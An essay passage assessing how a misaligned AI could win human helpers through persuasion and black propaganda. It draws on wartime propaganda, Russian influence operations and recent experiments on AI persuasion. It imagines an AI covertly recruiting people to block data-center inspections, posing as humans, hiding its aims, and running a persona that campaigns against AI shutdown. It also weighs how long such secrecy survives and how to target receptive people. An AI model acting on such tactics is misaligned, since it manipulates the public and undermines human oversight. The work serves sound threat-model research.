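A misaligned AI would have far less to draw on than a state does, because it has no ancestors, veterans or lost territory, and no one grows up thinking of its aims as their own. The Nazis could appeal to the nation, control every newspaper and provide full employment, but they still did not get most workers to replace their class loyalties with a national one. An AI that openly asked people to serve its own goals would be attempting a harder conversion with fewer means. It might convert some people who become attached to an AI system, but attachment to a companion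 is very different from a shared political identity.

Years of contact might partly offset the disadvantage. An AI tutor could talk to a child every day throughout their schooling, with far more patience than a Hitler Youth leader. But parents and schools would have to keep using it.

For many purposes, though, the AI would not need to convert anyone. Suppose its goal were to block a bill requiring outside inspections of data centers. It could look for people who already distrusted the government, feared for their jobs or disliked a politician who supported the bill, and give each of them a reason to campaign against it. They would be acting on their own convictions, and most would never learn that their campaign also served an AI.

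Conversation would also help an AI avoid the backfire that Adena and colleagues found, because the AI wouldn't have to mention the campaign to anyone likely to object.

The drawback of activating old loyalties is that the followers keep their own aims. People who opposed the inspections to protect their jobs might change sides if the AI's next project put those jobs at risk. German workers went on the cruises and kept their opinions, and an AI's recruits might likewise accept its help without changing theirs. The AI could rely on them for as long as its plans fit their cause. That might be long enough to defeat one law, but they probably wouldn't stay loyal once they discovered whom they were working for.

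## Did propaganda work better when it hid its source?

If an AI's recruits would quit on learning that they served it, the AI has an obvious reason to hide behind someone else. Propagandists have long done the same, and they classify propaganda by how it treats its source. White propaganda names its real source, as the BBC's wartime broadcasts to Germany did. Grey propaganda leaves the source unclear, and black propaganda names a false one.

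An AI could hide that it is a machine, or it could hide its aims. It might join a local campaign while posing as a nurse, or speak openly as an AI assistant while covertly promoting something its users never asked about. A false identity would help because people listen more readily to members of their own group than to outsiders, and an AI with strange aims is an extreme outsider.

### Delmer's German patriots

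Britain's best-known black propagandist was Sefton Delmer, a Berlin-born journalist who had interviewed Hitler in 1931. During the war he ran radio stations for the Political Warfare Executive, the British agency for propaganda to enemy countries. The first, Gustav Siegfried Eins, went on the air in May 1941 and claimed to be an illegal transmitter inside Germany. Peter Seckelmann, a refugee from Berlin, played its speaker, an old-school Prussian patriot called "der Chef" (the boss).

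The Chef insulted Churchill and admired the German army. He directed most of his anger at Nazi party officials, whom he accused of corruption and sexual depravity while soldiers died at the front. Delmer mixed invented scandals with real names and places, hoping to turn soldiers and civilians against the party without asking them to side with the enemy. In late 1943 he ended the series by staging the Chef's death at the hands of the Gestapo. An engineer who knew no German reportedly then played the recording again.

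Soldatensender Calais ("Soldiers' Radio Calais") broadcast from November 1943 to April 1945, disguised as part of the German military network. It offered dance music and fast, detailed news. Most of the news was true, but Delmer's team slipped in false or slanted items meant to make soldiers feel that the war was lost and they should look after themselves. A sister station tried to convince submarine crews that the Allies knew everything about their operations.

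Interrogations showed that many captured soldiers and sailors had heard the stations. Goebbels called Soldatensender Calais clever in his diary within weeks of its first broadcast. He worried about it even though he had no doubt that it came from England.

The interrogations are much weaker evidence of results. Prisoners had reason to please their captors, and a man who surrendered could hardly tell the effect of a radio program from the effects of bombing, hunger and defeat. Historians have not found a reliable way to separate these effects either.

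Peter Pomerantsev's biography of Delmer, *How to Win an Information War* (2024), is favorable to the stations but argues that many listeners guessed the British were behind Soldatensender Calais and tuned in anyway. Listening to enemy radio was a crime, and the disguise let a soldier say, perhaps even to himself, that he had taken the station for a German one.

One British forgery clearly deceived people. Werner Mölders, a famous Catholic fighter pilot, died in a plane crash in November 1941. Early the next year, British aircraft dropped copies of a letter he had supposedly written, suggesting that his faith mattered more to him than the regime did. Priests read it from the pulpit, and the authorities offered a large reward for finding its author. The letter gave Catholics who already resented the Nazis a hero who seemed to agree with them, so it probably drew on an existing loyalty more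 than it created a new one.

### Fake Britons and a rumor about AIDS

Germany had its own black stations. From 1940 the New British Broadcasting Station claimed to speak for patriotic Britons who wanted peace, and Workers' Challenge urged British workers to rise up against their bosses. Neither won a large following.

Germany's openly German broadcasts in English drew far more listeners. The BBC estimated that in early 1940 about six million Britons regularly listened to "Lord Haw-Haw", a nickname for several announcers but above all for William Joyce, who also wrote for the black stations. People tuned in out of curiosity, for amusement, or for news of missing servicemen that they could not get elsewhere. The BBC's German service also reached millions under its real name. An enemy could therefore attract listeners without hiding its identity, provided it offered something they wanted. But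 there is little sign that Joyce's listeners came to support Germany.

Soviet intelligence had a more lasting success with a single false claim. In 1983 *Patriot*, an Indian newspaper with Soviet ties, printed an anonymous letter in which a supposed American scientist claimed that the US military had created the AIDS virus. Soviet media took up the story in 1985, and Jakob Segal, an East German biophysicist, made scientific-sounding arguments for it. By 1987 the story had appeared in more than 80 countries. Soviet officials disowned it that year under American pressure, and in 1992 the head of Russia's foreign intelligence service acknowledged that Soviet intelligence had been involved.

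The rumor persisted after it was exposed. When Laura Bogart and Sheryl Thorburn surveyed 500 African Americans in the early 2000s, more than a quarter agreed that AIDS came from a government laboratory. We cannot tell how many of them would have believed this without the Soviet campaign. Similar rumors were already circulating in the United States, and Black Americans had good reason to be suspicious, because government doctors had left Black men in Tuskegee, Alabama, untreated for syphilis for decades.

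### Russian accounts in the 2016 election

Social media made black propaganda cheaper and easier to measure. Before the 2016 US presidential election, the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organization close to the government, ran accounts under false American identities. It mostly favored Donald Trump and tried to deepen political divisions.

Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, studied 1,496 Americans who had answered surveys during the campaign and let researchers see whom they followed on Twitter. The team collected eight months of posts from the accounts these people followed and looked for ones from the agency. It then tested whether people with more Russian posts in their feeds had changed their opinions or choice of candidate more than others had.

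One percent of the respondents accounted for 70 percent of the exposure, and ten percent accounted for 98 percent. Strong Republicans had about nine times as many Russian posts in their feeds as Democrats or independents, so the campaign mostly reached people who already favored Trump. Even in the last month, the average respondent's feed contained about 4 Russian posts a day, compared with 106 from national news organizations and 35 from politicians.

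Eady and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between exposure to the Russian posts and changes in people's positions on eight issues, in how far apart they thought the candidates were, or in their votes. They estimated that the posts reduced Trump's vote share by 0.18 percentage points, with a 90 percent interval from a loss of 1.15 points to a gain of 0.78. That rules out a large swing but not a very small one. Trump won Wisconsin by only 0.77 points, though Hillary Clinton would have needed several other states as well to win the election.

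The design could miss other effects. It covered only Twitter, and it counted posts that appeared in people's feeds, whether or not anyone read them. Exposure was not random, so differences between the people who saw many posts and those who saw few could have hidden an effect. The study also left out the hacking of Democratic Party emails. Eady and colleagues suggest that the influence campaign's largest effect may have come from convincing Americans that it had worked, giving them a reason to distrust the election result.

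The study also did not measure mobilization beyond voting. In May 2016, two of the agency's Facebook pages called opposing demonstrations outside the same Islamic center in Houston, and several dozen people came. The special counsel Robert Mueller later reported that some of the agency's rallies drew few people or none, while others drew hundreds. The Americans who took part did not know they were acting for the agency. But they were demonstrating for causes they already supported, and nothing suggests that the agency could have brought them out for a cause of its own.

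### Does an AI label weaken a message?

Unlike these cases, experiments on AI labels compare the same message with and without its real source. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans a message written by OpenAI's GPT-4o in favor of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written it, others that a human policy expert had, and the rest nothing about the author.

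The messages raised support by 9.74 percentage points on average, and the labels made no significant difference. Support rose about 1 point less with the AI label than with the human label, a difference that could easily be chance. Compared with no label, the AI label might have reduced the gain by at most about 1.7 points, judging by the 95 percent confidence interval. Most participants believed the labels, so disbelief does not explain the result. Older people, however, responded less well to the AI label than to the human one.

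Earlier results were mixed. According to *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, participants in one experiment judged the same arguments less persuasive when they were labeled as coming from an AI rather than a human. In another, people liked vaccine messages less if they thought an AI had written them. The results may differ partly because the studies measured different things. People can rate a message lower because of its author and still change their minds after reading it, and Gallegos and colleagues measured the change in opinion directly.

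Their test was also an easy one for an honest AI, because few people had firm views on the four policies and the label described the AI as an expert. Most importantly, the label identified who had written the message but not why. Disclosing that an AI wrote a message is much milder than also disclosing that it did so because it wants the reader's help.

Posing as human may even make an AI less persuasive. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had participants hold text conversations without knowing whether their partner was a person or an AI. When the researchers made the AI write at human length and speed, participants rated it as more humanlike, but it moved their opinions 4.2 percentage points less than the unrestricted AI did. An AI posing as a person in a live chat would need similar limits on its length and speed, or it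 would risk being detected.

### The Zurich test on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich tested undisclosed AI-written comments on people who had not agreed to take part. They chose r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where users post an opinion, invite others to argue against it and award a "delta" to any comment that changes their view. *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the team's summary, describes comments on 1,061 posts, of which the researchers kept 478 after discarding posts that users had deleted.

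The comments earned deltas 17 percent of the time when the AI was given only the post, and 18 percent when it was also given guesses about the author's age, sex, politics and other traits. A version trained on the forum's past successes earned them 9 percent of the time, and human comments about 3 percent. The researchers reported that no user had said they suspected an AI was writing.

Many of the comments also gave a false identity for the speaker. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, examined 1,532 comments that the forum's moderators later released, and found that 43 percent claimed some personal identity or experience. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the invented speakers included a rape victim, a trauma counselor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter.

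These results don't show whether concealment helped, because no account disclosed that it was an AI. The forum's users had also asked for counterarguments, which few people do elsewhere. A delta records only what someone was willing to concede that day, and the human average includes hasty comments by people who may not have been trying hard.

The study is open to serious ethical objections because the researchers deceived people without their consent and broke the forum's rule against AI-written comments. They argued that asking permission would have made the study impossible and that someone had checked every comment for harm. The university at first defended the project, saying that its insights were important and its risks minimal, but gave the lead researcher a formal warning. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the study one of the worst violations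 of research ethics she had ever seen.

According to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, the university said its ethics committee had recommended changes but that the committee's decisions were not legally binding. The researchers eventually apologized, and Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reports that they gave up publication and any further use of the data.

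Exposing the experiment also harmed people who had no part in it. Sara Gilbert, research director of Cornell's Citizens and Technology Lab, asked whether the forum could still serve its purpose if members no longer trusted that they were talking to people. A covert AI campaign could likewise make it harder for honest strangers to persuade one another, even if it failed.

### A known assistant with a hidden aim

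An AI can mislead people about its purpose without pretending to be human. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 Americans to use it for everyday tasks. After four weeks, they gave some users a version that secretly argued against their opinion of a universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever there was a natural opening in the conversation. Other users kept the ordinary chatbot, and some of these had one conversation at the end in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

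Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while one open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a question about paying everyone $1,500 a month, the hidden persuasion had an effect of about 1 percentage point and the open conversation about 21.

The secret version rarely found an opening. It mentioned basic income in about 3.4 percent of conversations, even though the researchers had added features to the site to encourage talk about the economy, and 40 percent of its users never saw the subject come up. To estimate the effect on people who did meet the hidden argument, Velez and colleagues divided the overall effect by the 51-percentage-point increase in the share of users who met it at least once:

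0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations.

That is still only about a fifth of the open conversation's effect. Brevity probably explains part of the gap, since the hidden version included a median of 54 words about basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. Timing matters too, because the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, while many people in the hidden group had last seen the argument days or weeks earlier.

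People could easily tell that the open chatbot was trying to persuade them, but it persuaded them anyway. Users of the secret version trusted the chatbot about as much as others did, but were slightly more likely to call it biased and slightly less willing to keep using it. Hiding the aim limited what the chatbot could say, and the aim still did not go entirely unnoticed.

The experiment covered only one issue and used a chatbot instructed to be discreet. Participants also knew they were in a study and might see persuasive material. An AI with access to many more conversations could wait for the few users who raised the right subject themselves. Still, the experiment is good evidence that an assistant could not easily change ordinary users' politics through passing remarks.

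### How far covert AI accounts have reached

People running secret influence campaigns now use AI to write posts, articles and invented biographies. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two campaigns that probably originated in China. The people behind one posed as Americans and blamed data centers for rising electricity bills, a complaint that many real Americans share. Most of the posts drew little or no visible response. OpenAI put the activity in the lowest category of the Breakout Scale, which ranks influence operations by how far they spread beyond their own accounts. OpenAI was a target of the other campaign and has an interest in data centers, so it was not a neutral observer, but its finding that the activity failed does not make its own warnings more convincing.

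Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers larger operations with similar results. A French advertising agency used Claude to help fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles in some 20 languages, and backed them with more than 250 commenting accounts on X. Most of the articles Anthropic identified attracted little engagement from real people. A Turkish company sold a system with about a thousand fake accounts, aimed mainly at Malaysia, and its own dashboard reported millions of views for one official. Anthropic could not verify that figure and found no sign that the material spread into real communities.

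The widest real audiences came through state media. In the Central African Republic, a Russian operative used Claude to prepare material for Radio Lengo Songo, which broadcast it daily as if it were local journalism. Listeners knew the station but not who had shaped its news. The false local identity was useful because the station already had an audience, whereas the French agency's invented newspapers started with none.

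These reports probably omit the most successful operations, because companies can describe only the ones they catch. Anthropic also stopped some campaigns before they could build a following. In every case people chose the aims and used AI to write, so no case shows what an AI would do with a false identity of its own. The cases do show that an operation needs more than an unlimited supply of fluent text to attract readers.

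### What exposure destroys

Hiding the source seems to help most when the propaganda appears to come from someone or something people already trust, such as a dead hero or a familiar radio station. Otherwise the advantage is small or unproven. Lord Haw-Haw's openly German broadcasts drew a larger audience than Germany's fake British stations, and Gallegos and colleagues found that readers hardly cared whether an AI had written a policy argument. If people would accept an AI's case on its merits, the AI might do as well without hiding that it is the source.

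The damage from exposure depends on what the propagandist has created. A claim can survive exposure of its source, as the AIDS story did, because people who have repeated it and found their own reasons to believe it no longer need that source. In his memoir, *Black Boomerang* (1962), Delmer worried that his own tales of decent officers at odds with the Nazis had similarly helped postwar Germans believe that the army was innocent of Nazi crimes.

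Loyalty to a person is more fragile. Listeners who admired the Chef admired a Prussian officer who did not exist, and Britain could not have revealed itself and claimed that admiration. An AI could win stronger loyalty than Delmer did, because its invented person could answer messages and become a friend. That person could even campaign against shutting down AI systems, as a human activist might. But followers would be friends with the invented person, not the AI, and any who learned the truth would lose both the friend and their reason for helping.

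Exposure partly served the Russian agency, which wanted Americans to distrust one another, because news of its interference gave them another reason to do so. An AI that needed continuing help would have much more to lose from exposure, and the risk would grow with every recruit. If each recruit independently had a 1 percent chance of discovering the deception and telling others, the secret would survive about 90 percent of the time with 10 recruits (0.99¹⁰), about 37 percent with 100, and almost never with 1,000. The 1 percent is invented, but any fixed risk per person has the same effect. A false identity therefore suits an AI that needs a few people for a short time better than one that needs a mass movement.

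## Does a conversation with an AI persuade more than a broadcast message?

Early research on AI propaganda tested it as a kind of broadcast, in which a model wrote an article and people read it. For *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024) took six articles from covert campaigns that probably originated in Russia or Iran. They gave OpenAI's GPT-3 a sentence or two from each, plus three propaganda articles on other subjects as examples, and had it write its own versions.

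In a December 2021 survey of 8,221 Americans, 24.4 percent of those who had read nothing on a topic agreed with the main claim of an article about it, such as that Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for the US–Mexico border wall. Agreement was 47.4 percent among those who read the original article and 43.5 percent among those who read GPT-3's version. When a person improved GPT-3's instructions and picked the best of three outputs, agreement reached 52.7 percent.

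These are large effects, but people who have just read an obscure claim often have little else to judge it by, and the study did not test whether they still believed it later. It mainly showed that a propagandist could save labor. *Generative propaganda*, a study of a state-backed website, found that AI tools helped the site publish more articles on a wider range of subjects.

### Talking against reading and watching

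Later experiments let participants argue back, which readers of an article cannot do. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports the largest of these, three experiments involving 76,977 people in the UK, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, exchanged two to ten rounds of messages with a model that was trying to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

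In a study by Hackenburg and colleagues, talking with an AI model was about 50% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message from it. A message by GPT-4o moved opinions by 6.1 points, and a conversation moved them 2.94 points more. For GPT-4.5, the message moved opinions by 6.9 points and a conversation moved them 3.60 points more.

Part of that gain may have come from length, since the conversations lasted nine minutes on average, far longer than it takes to read 200 words. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025), a smaller American study, found that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

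A short text is also a poor substitute for a broadcast. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) compared a chatbot with video. Some participants talked to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet about whether undocumented immigrants should pay the lower college fees that states charge their residents. Others watched a teacher describe talented students who could not afford college because of their immigration status. Both the conversation and the video raised support for the lower fees by about 13 percentage points. In a second experiment, a newer Claude was no more persuasive than campaign ads of 30 to 60 seconds.

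The result changed with the next generation of models. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested four of them on the same immigration question in August 2025. Conversations raised support by 20.3 points on average, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video. The models also did better on the minimum wage, by 13.6 points to 5.9, though the 5.9 is adjusted from an earlier sample. A conversation with a good model now seems to persuade more than a good ad, at least when people have agreed to sit through either one.

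### Candidates are harder to sell than policies

In December 2025 *Nature* published experiments by Hause Lin, David Rand and colleagues on real elections. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) describes how 2,306 Americans talked to a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 presidential election. The participants knew it would try to persuade them. The researchers ran similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland.

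*AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that the American conversations raised support for the chatbot's candidate by about 2 to 3 points out of 100, while political advertising usually shifts vote choice by less than one point. The comparison is loose because the ads and the chatbots were tested on different people in different settings. In Massachusetts, where the chatbot discussed a ballot measure to legalize psychedelic drugs, the effect was more than 10 points.

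That difference fits the historical evidence on old loyalties. Most Americans in 2024 already had strong feelings about Trump, while few had spent years identifying with one side of the debate over psychedelics. The chatbots could readily change people's opinions about a policy but shifted their political allegiances much less.

These chatbots had more effect on opponents of the candidate they promoted than on supporters, which fits less well with Lazarsfeld's view that campaigns mostly reinforce existing opinions. Supporters had less room to move up the scale, which may explain some of the difference. Still, a single conversation did shift opponents slightly, so AI persuasion is not limited to activating existing leanings.

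### Facts matter more than knowing the listener

Tailoring arguments to each person made AI only slightly more persuasive in the *Science* experiments, though many people had expected AI to persuade this way. Hackenburg and colleagues tested three methods. They put a participant's initial opinion and reasons into the model's instructions, trained models on conversations labeled with details such as age and party, and used the same details to select replies. Together these methods added 0.43 points to an effect of about 8.5, and no method added more than one point. The Zurich researchers' guesses about Reddit users had made similarly little difference.

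Training mattered more. Two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size but trained differently after the initial stage, differed by 3.5 points. By comparison, the researchers estimated that building a model with ten times the computing power would add only 1.6. They also trained a second model specifically to make the first more persuasive:

1. The second model learned from 56,283 earlier conversations to predict which replies would change a person's mind.
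2. At each turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies.
3. The second model scored them, and the participant saw only the one with the highest score.

This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to about 9, matching the older version of GPT-4o. A group without a large laboratory's resources could therefore build a persuasive model.

Models told to give facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Some methods that human campaigners favor did worse than the basic instruction to be persuasive. One was deep canvassing, in which the persuader listens sympathetically and asks about the other person's experiences. Across the eight strategies tested, each extra factual claim per conversation was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points.

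Many of the chatbots' claims were inaccurate. Fact-checking rated 81 percent as accurate overall, but when the newer GPT-4o was told to use information, its accuracy fell from 78 to 62 percent. The researchers estimated that a chatbot with the most persuasive combination of settings would move opinions by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who initially disagreed, and that about 30 percent of its claims would be inaccurate.

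Falsehood does not seem to have been what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Rand, who worked on both the *Nature* and *Science* studies, said in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth." A model pressed for many facts probably runs out of accurate ones and starts including false ones.

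However, Chen and colleagues gave the same information prompt to newer models and found no overall benefit, perhaps because these models already offer plenty of facts without being asked. The prompt reduced GPT-4.1's effect from 17.1 to 12.7 points.

### Debaters and canvassers lose

The comparisons so far have been between AI and messages that people prepared in advance. In 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, participants instead held a text conversation about one of ten British policies with either an AI or a human persuader.

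AI moved opinions 8.2 points more than ordinary survey workers did and 5.6 points more than the winners of a persuasion tournament did. It also beat 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, by 4.6 points. The debaters had chosen the issues, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for a top prize of £1,000. AI beat 19 professional canvassers by 5.9 points, though they had typically held about 10,000 conversations each in their careers.

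The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practice against the AI, see how much each of their past conversations had changed the other person's view, and read what the AI would have written in their place. Afterward they made over 50 percent more factual claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness rose by only about one point, which could easily be chance. They still trailed the AI by 4.1 points.

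The gap disappeared when the AI had to roughly match the debaters' length and speed. It normally sent about 294 words almost instantly, while a debater took a minute and a half to write 54. Under these limits, it did as well as the coached debaters, give or take about 1.7 points, and its factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. So the AI had won mostly by saying more in the time available, and did not need special insight into people.

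Participants' sense that the AI had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of its claims that were inaccurate. True and false claims were about equally associated with persuasion. Making many claims is therefore useful to a dishonest persuader, even if lying gives no extra advantage.

The test suited the AI in some ways. Canvassers normally speak to people, but here they had to type. Nobody could paste in a prepared answer, and all the persuaders were strangers to the participants. A friend, or a party agitator who worked at the next bench, might have done better than any of the humans tested.

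### Ten months later

Persuasion that fades within weeks can still win an election if it comes at the right time, but it will not sustain a movement. About a third of the effect in the United States remained after a month in the *Nature* study, and 36 to 42 percent remained in the *Science* study. In Chen and colleagues' 2025 experiment, the chatbot's effect lasted no longer than the video's, as both fell from about 13 points to about 5 in five weeks.

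The longest follow-up comes from the comparison with experts. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues questioned 2,782 of the participants again, a median of ten months after their conversations. In this group, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95 percent confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero.

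A conversation of about 14 minutes still had some effect after ten months, which is impressive, but by then the AI's lead over humans was only 1.5 points. The effects of China's politics textbooks lasted better, but students had spent years with the books. An AI might likewise need to keep talking to people to maintain its effect. None of these experiments tested whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate.

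### The persuasion rate

Studies of persuasion are hard to compare because they reach different shares of their audience and start from different levels of support. DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2009), in *Persuasion*, a review of research on voters, consumers, donors and investors, use a measure called the persuasion rate to adjust for both:

f = 100 × (y_T − y_C) / (e_T − e_C) × 1 / (1 − y_0)

Here y_T and y_C are the shares of the treatment and control groups who do what the persuader wants, and e_T and e_C are the shares who receive the message. The share who would do what the persuader wants without any message is y_0. The result, f, is the percentage of people who change their behavior, out of those who received the message and were not already persuaded.

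A small rise in turnout can reflect a high persuasion rate, which is the share of people who vote because they received a message, among recipients who would not otherwise have voted. Suppose a mailing reaches only 10 percent of the treatment group and raises the group's turnout by one percentage point, and 80 percent would have voted anyway. The persuasion rate is then 100 × 0.01 / (0.1 × 0.2), or 50 percent. In a 1998 experiment in New Haven, before persuasive chatbots existed, visits from canvassers had a persuasion rate of about 16 percent, compared with 1 percent for mailings with the same content.

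The formula can also be applied loosely to opinions. In Goldstein and colleagues' survey, everyone in the treatment group read an article, and 43.5 percent of those who read one by GPT-3 agreed with its claim, compared with 24.4 percent of the control group. GPT-3's persuasion rate was therefore 100 × (0.435 − 0.244) / (1 − 0.244), or about 25 percent. These rates are rough guides, because *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion* shows that the usual formula often overstates the share of unpersuaded people whom a message would persuade.

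A message with a high persuasion rate can still change public opinion very little if few people see it, because the formula for the rate divides by exposure. If only 1 percent of a population read GPT-3's article, agreement across the population would rise by about 0.2 percentage points (0.25 × 0.01 × 0.756).

### Millions of viewers or a few conversations

Chen and colleagues tested how hard it is to get people to talk to a political chatbot. They ran an advertisement on Meta's platforms that offered a dollar for a conversation. Of the 8,253 people who saw it, 73 (about 0.9 percent) wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. Viewers don't have to choose to watch an unskippable video ad, and YouTube estimated that a month of these ads would reach 42 million people.

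The number of people a campaign wins over is roughly

people reached × share who engage × effect on each × share of the effect that lasts.

Suppose a video ad and an AI conversation each start with an audience of 42 million. The survey experiment found that both had an immediate effect of 13 percentage points. Chen and colleagues asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of the video ad's effect would survive outside a survey, where nobody has told viewers to pay attention. The lowest guess was 1 percent, which would reduce the ad's effect to 0.13 points, while the conversation keeps its full 13.

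| Step | Weak video ad | Strong conversation |
|---|---|---|
| People reached | 42,000,000 | 42,000,000 |
| Share who engage | 100% | 0.88% |
| People who engage | 42,000,000 | about 371,500 |
| Immediate effect | 0.13 points | 13 points |
| Share of the effect left after five weeks | 5/13 | 5/13 |
| Extra supporters after five weeks | 21,000 | about 18,600 |

The conversation affects each participant a hundred times as much as the ad affects each viewer, but only one person in 113 takes part, so the ad has a slightly larger total effect.

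The result depends heavily on the guess that 1 percent of the ad's effect would survive. The experts' median answer was 14 percent. At 14 percent, the ad would gain 294,000 supporters, nearly 16 times as many as the conversation. Chen and colleagues used the same 1 percent guess to estimate that a chatbot would cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter and video ads $100. At 14 percent, the ads would cost about $7.

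Getting more people to talk to the chatbot would increase its total more than making it more persuasive. Doubling the effect of each conversation would bring the total to about 37,000, whereas persuading 10 percent of the audience to talk would bring it to 210,000. An AI that people already use every day would not need to advertise for conversations, but it would still have to steer them to the subject. The secretly persuasive assistant that Velez and colleagues built did so in only 3.4 percent of conversations.

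The ad in the example runs for only a month and competes with many other messages, whereas a state with a broadcasting monopoly could repeat its message on every channel for years.

### What paid participants can show

Nearly all the participants in these experiments were paid to take part, so they were already past the point where 99 percent of the people who saw the Meta ad dropped out. In the *Science* experiments they could leave after two rounds without losing their fee, yet the average conversation lasted seven, which is some evidence of real interest. But they had signed up to answer surveys and had set aside time to do so. Chen and colleagues compared transcripts and found that their paid survey participants seemed more persuadable, or more willing to engage, than people who had come through Meta.

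Paying participants is a smaller problem for comparisons within an experiment, because the debaters and the AI talked to the same kind of people. But it may still have helped the AI, whose advantage came from long messages full of facts. Unpaid readers might stop reading those messages, and would be less likely to lose patience with the debaters' shorter replies.

Survey participants may also say what they think the researchers want to hear. That cannot explain the whole effect, since some of it remained months later, when most people would have had little reason to keep giving those answers. A more serious limitation is that only one side spoke during the experiment. In an election, both campaigns could use chatbots, and much of their influence might cancel out, since the *Nature* study found that chatbots for either candidate could win people over.

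The AI experiments above measured what people said they thought. Others, including one with canvassers from the same firm, tested whether AI could get people to act, for example by signing petitions or giving money.

### If personalization is not the main advantage

The small effect of personalization makes it less likely that, as many people fear, an AI with a detailed profile of someone could find an argument that person cannot resist. It also means privacy rules would offer limited protection, because a chatbot that knows nothing about a user in advance is almost as persuasive as one with a profile of them.

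The experiments tested only some of what people mean by personalization. Even the chatbots without a profile could tailor their replies to what each participant wrote. The profiles contained only an opinion, a short explanation and a few facts such as age and party. An assistant that had talked to someone every day for a year would know far more about them, and might use that knowledge better.

Personal information could also be more useful for choosing whom to talk to than for deciding what to say. The experiments assigned people to conversations at random, so they could not measure the benefit of choosing the most receptive people. In the worked example, an AI that could identify the 1 percent of people willing to talk would not have to advertise to the other 99 percent.

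If volume of information is the main advantage, an AI will be most persuasive on topics where there is plenty of information to use. For policies such as the minimum wage, it can draw on decades of studies, statistics and arguments. A misaligned AI arguing for an aim that no human shares would have no such supply. It could invent evidence, but if it argued for an ordinary policy that happened to serve its aim, it could cite facts that listeners could look up.

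## Does persuasion by AI lead people to act, and to act together?

An AI that wanted to block a law would gain little from people who came to agree with it and then did nothing. Until recently, nearly all the research on AI persuasion measured opinions. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, measured what 14,779 British adults did. Their two experiments worked like this:

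1. Participants rated their support for one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as voting reform, facial recognition and the treatment of pigs, and for the organization behind it.
2. They chatted with an AI model for about seven minutes. Most of them got a model that tried to make them sign, under instructions not to reveal that aim. A control group talked about a neutral subject such as recycling.
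3. Everyone then had the chance to sign. Signing meant opening a separate web page, entering a name and email address, and agreeing to receive emails from the organization. Only people who finished every step counted.

The persuasive conversations raised petition signing by 12.8 percentage points in September 2025 and by 19.7 points in March 2026. The second experiment used newer models, but it also used different instructions and some different petitions, so we cannot attribute the larger effect to the models.

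The first experiment also tested other acts. Participants who had talked to the persuasive model gave the petition's sponsor 8 pence more of their bonus and were 11.3 percentage points more likely to leave money with the sponsor rather than move it to another charity. The AI had the least success with the most tedious task, in which participants could click on the screen up to 100 times to raise 3 pence per click for the sponsor. The conversation added only 2.3 clicks, and this effect was not statistically significant when the petition on child poverty was excluded.

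These experiments had no comparison group that read a leaflet or watched a video about the same petition, so we don't know how much the conversation itself contributed. Some participants may only have needed a reason to think about the petition for seven minutes. Still, the effects were comparable to, and often larger than, those in earlier petition experiments, including some with face-to-face canvassers.

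### Who changed their minds and who signed

The conversations that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. In the first experiment, the correlation between the effect on support for the petition and the effect on signing it was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and instructions. In the second, it was 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that they found no evidence of a correlation, which is weaker than evidence that there is none. By the standard formula, a correlation of 0.18 from eight data points is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8.

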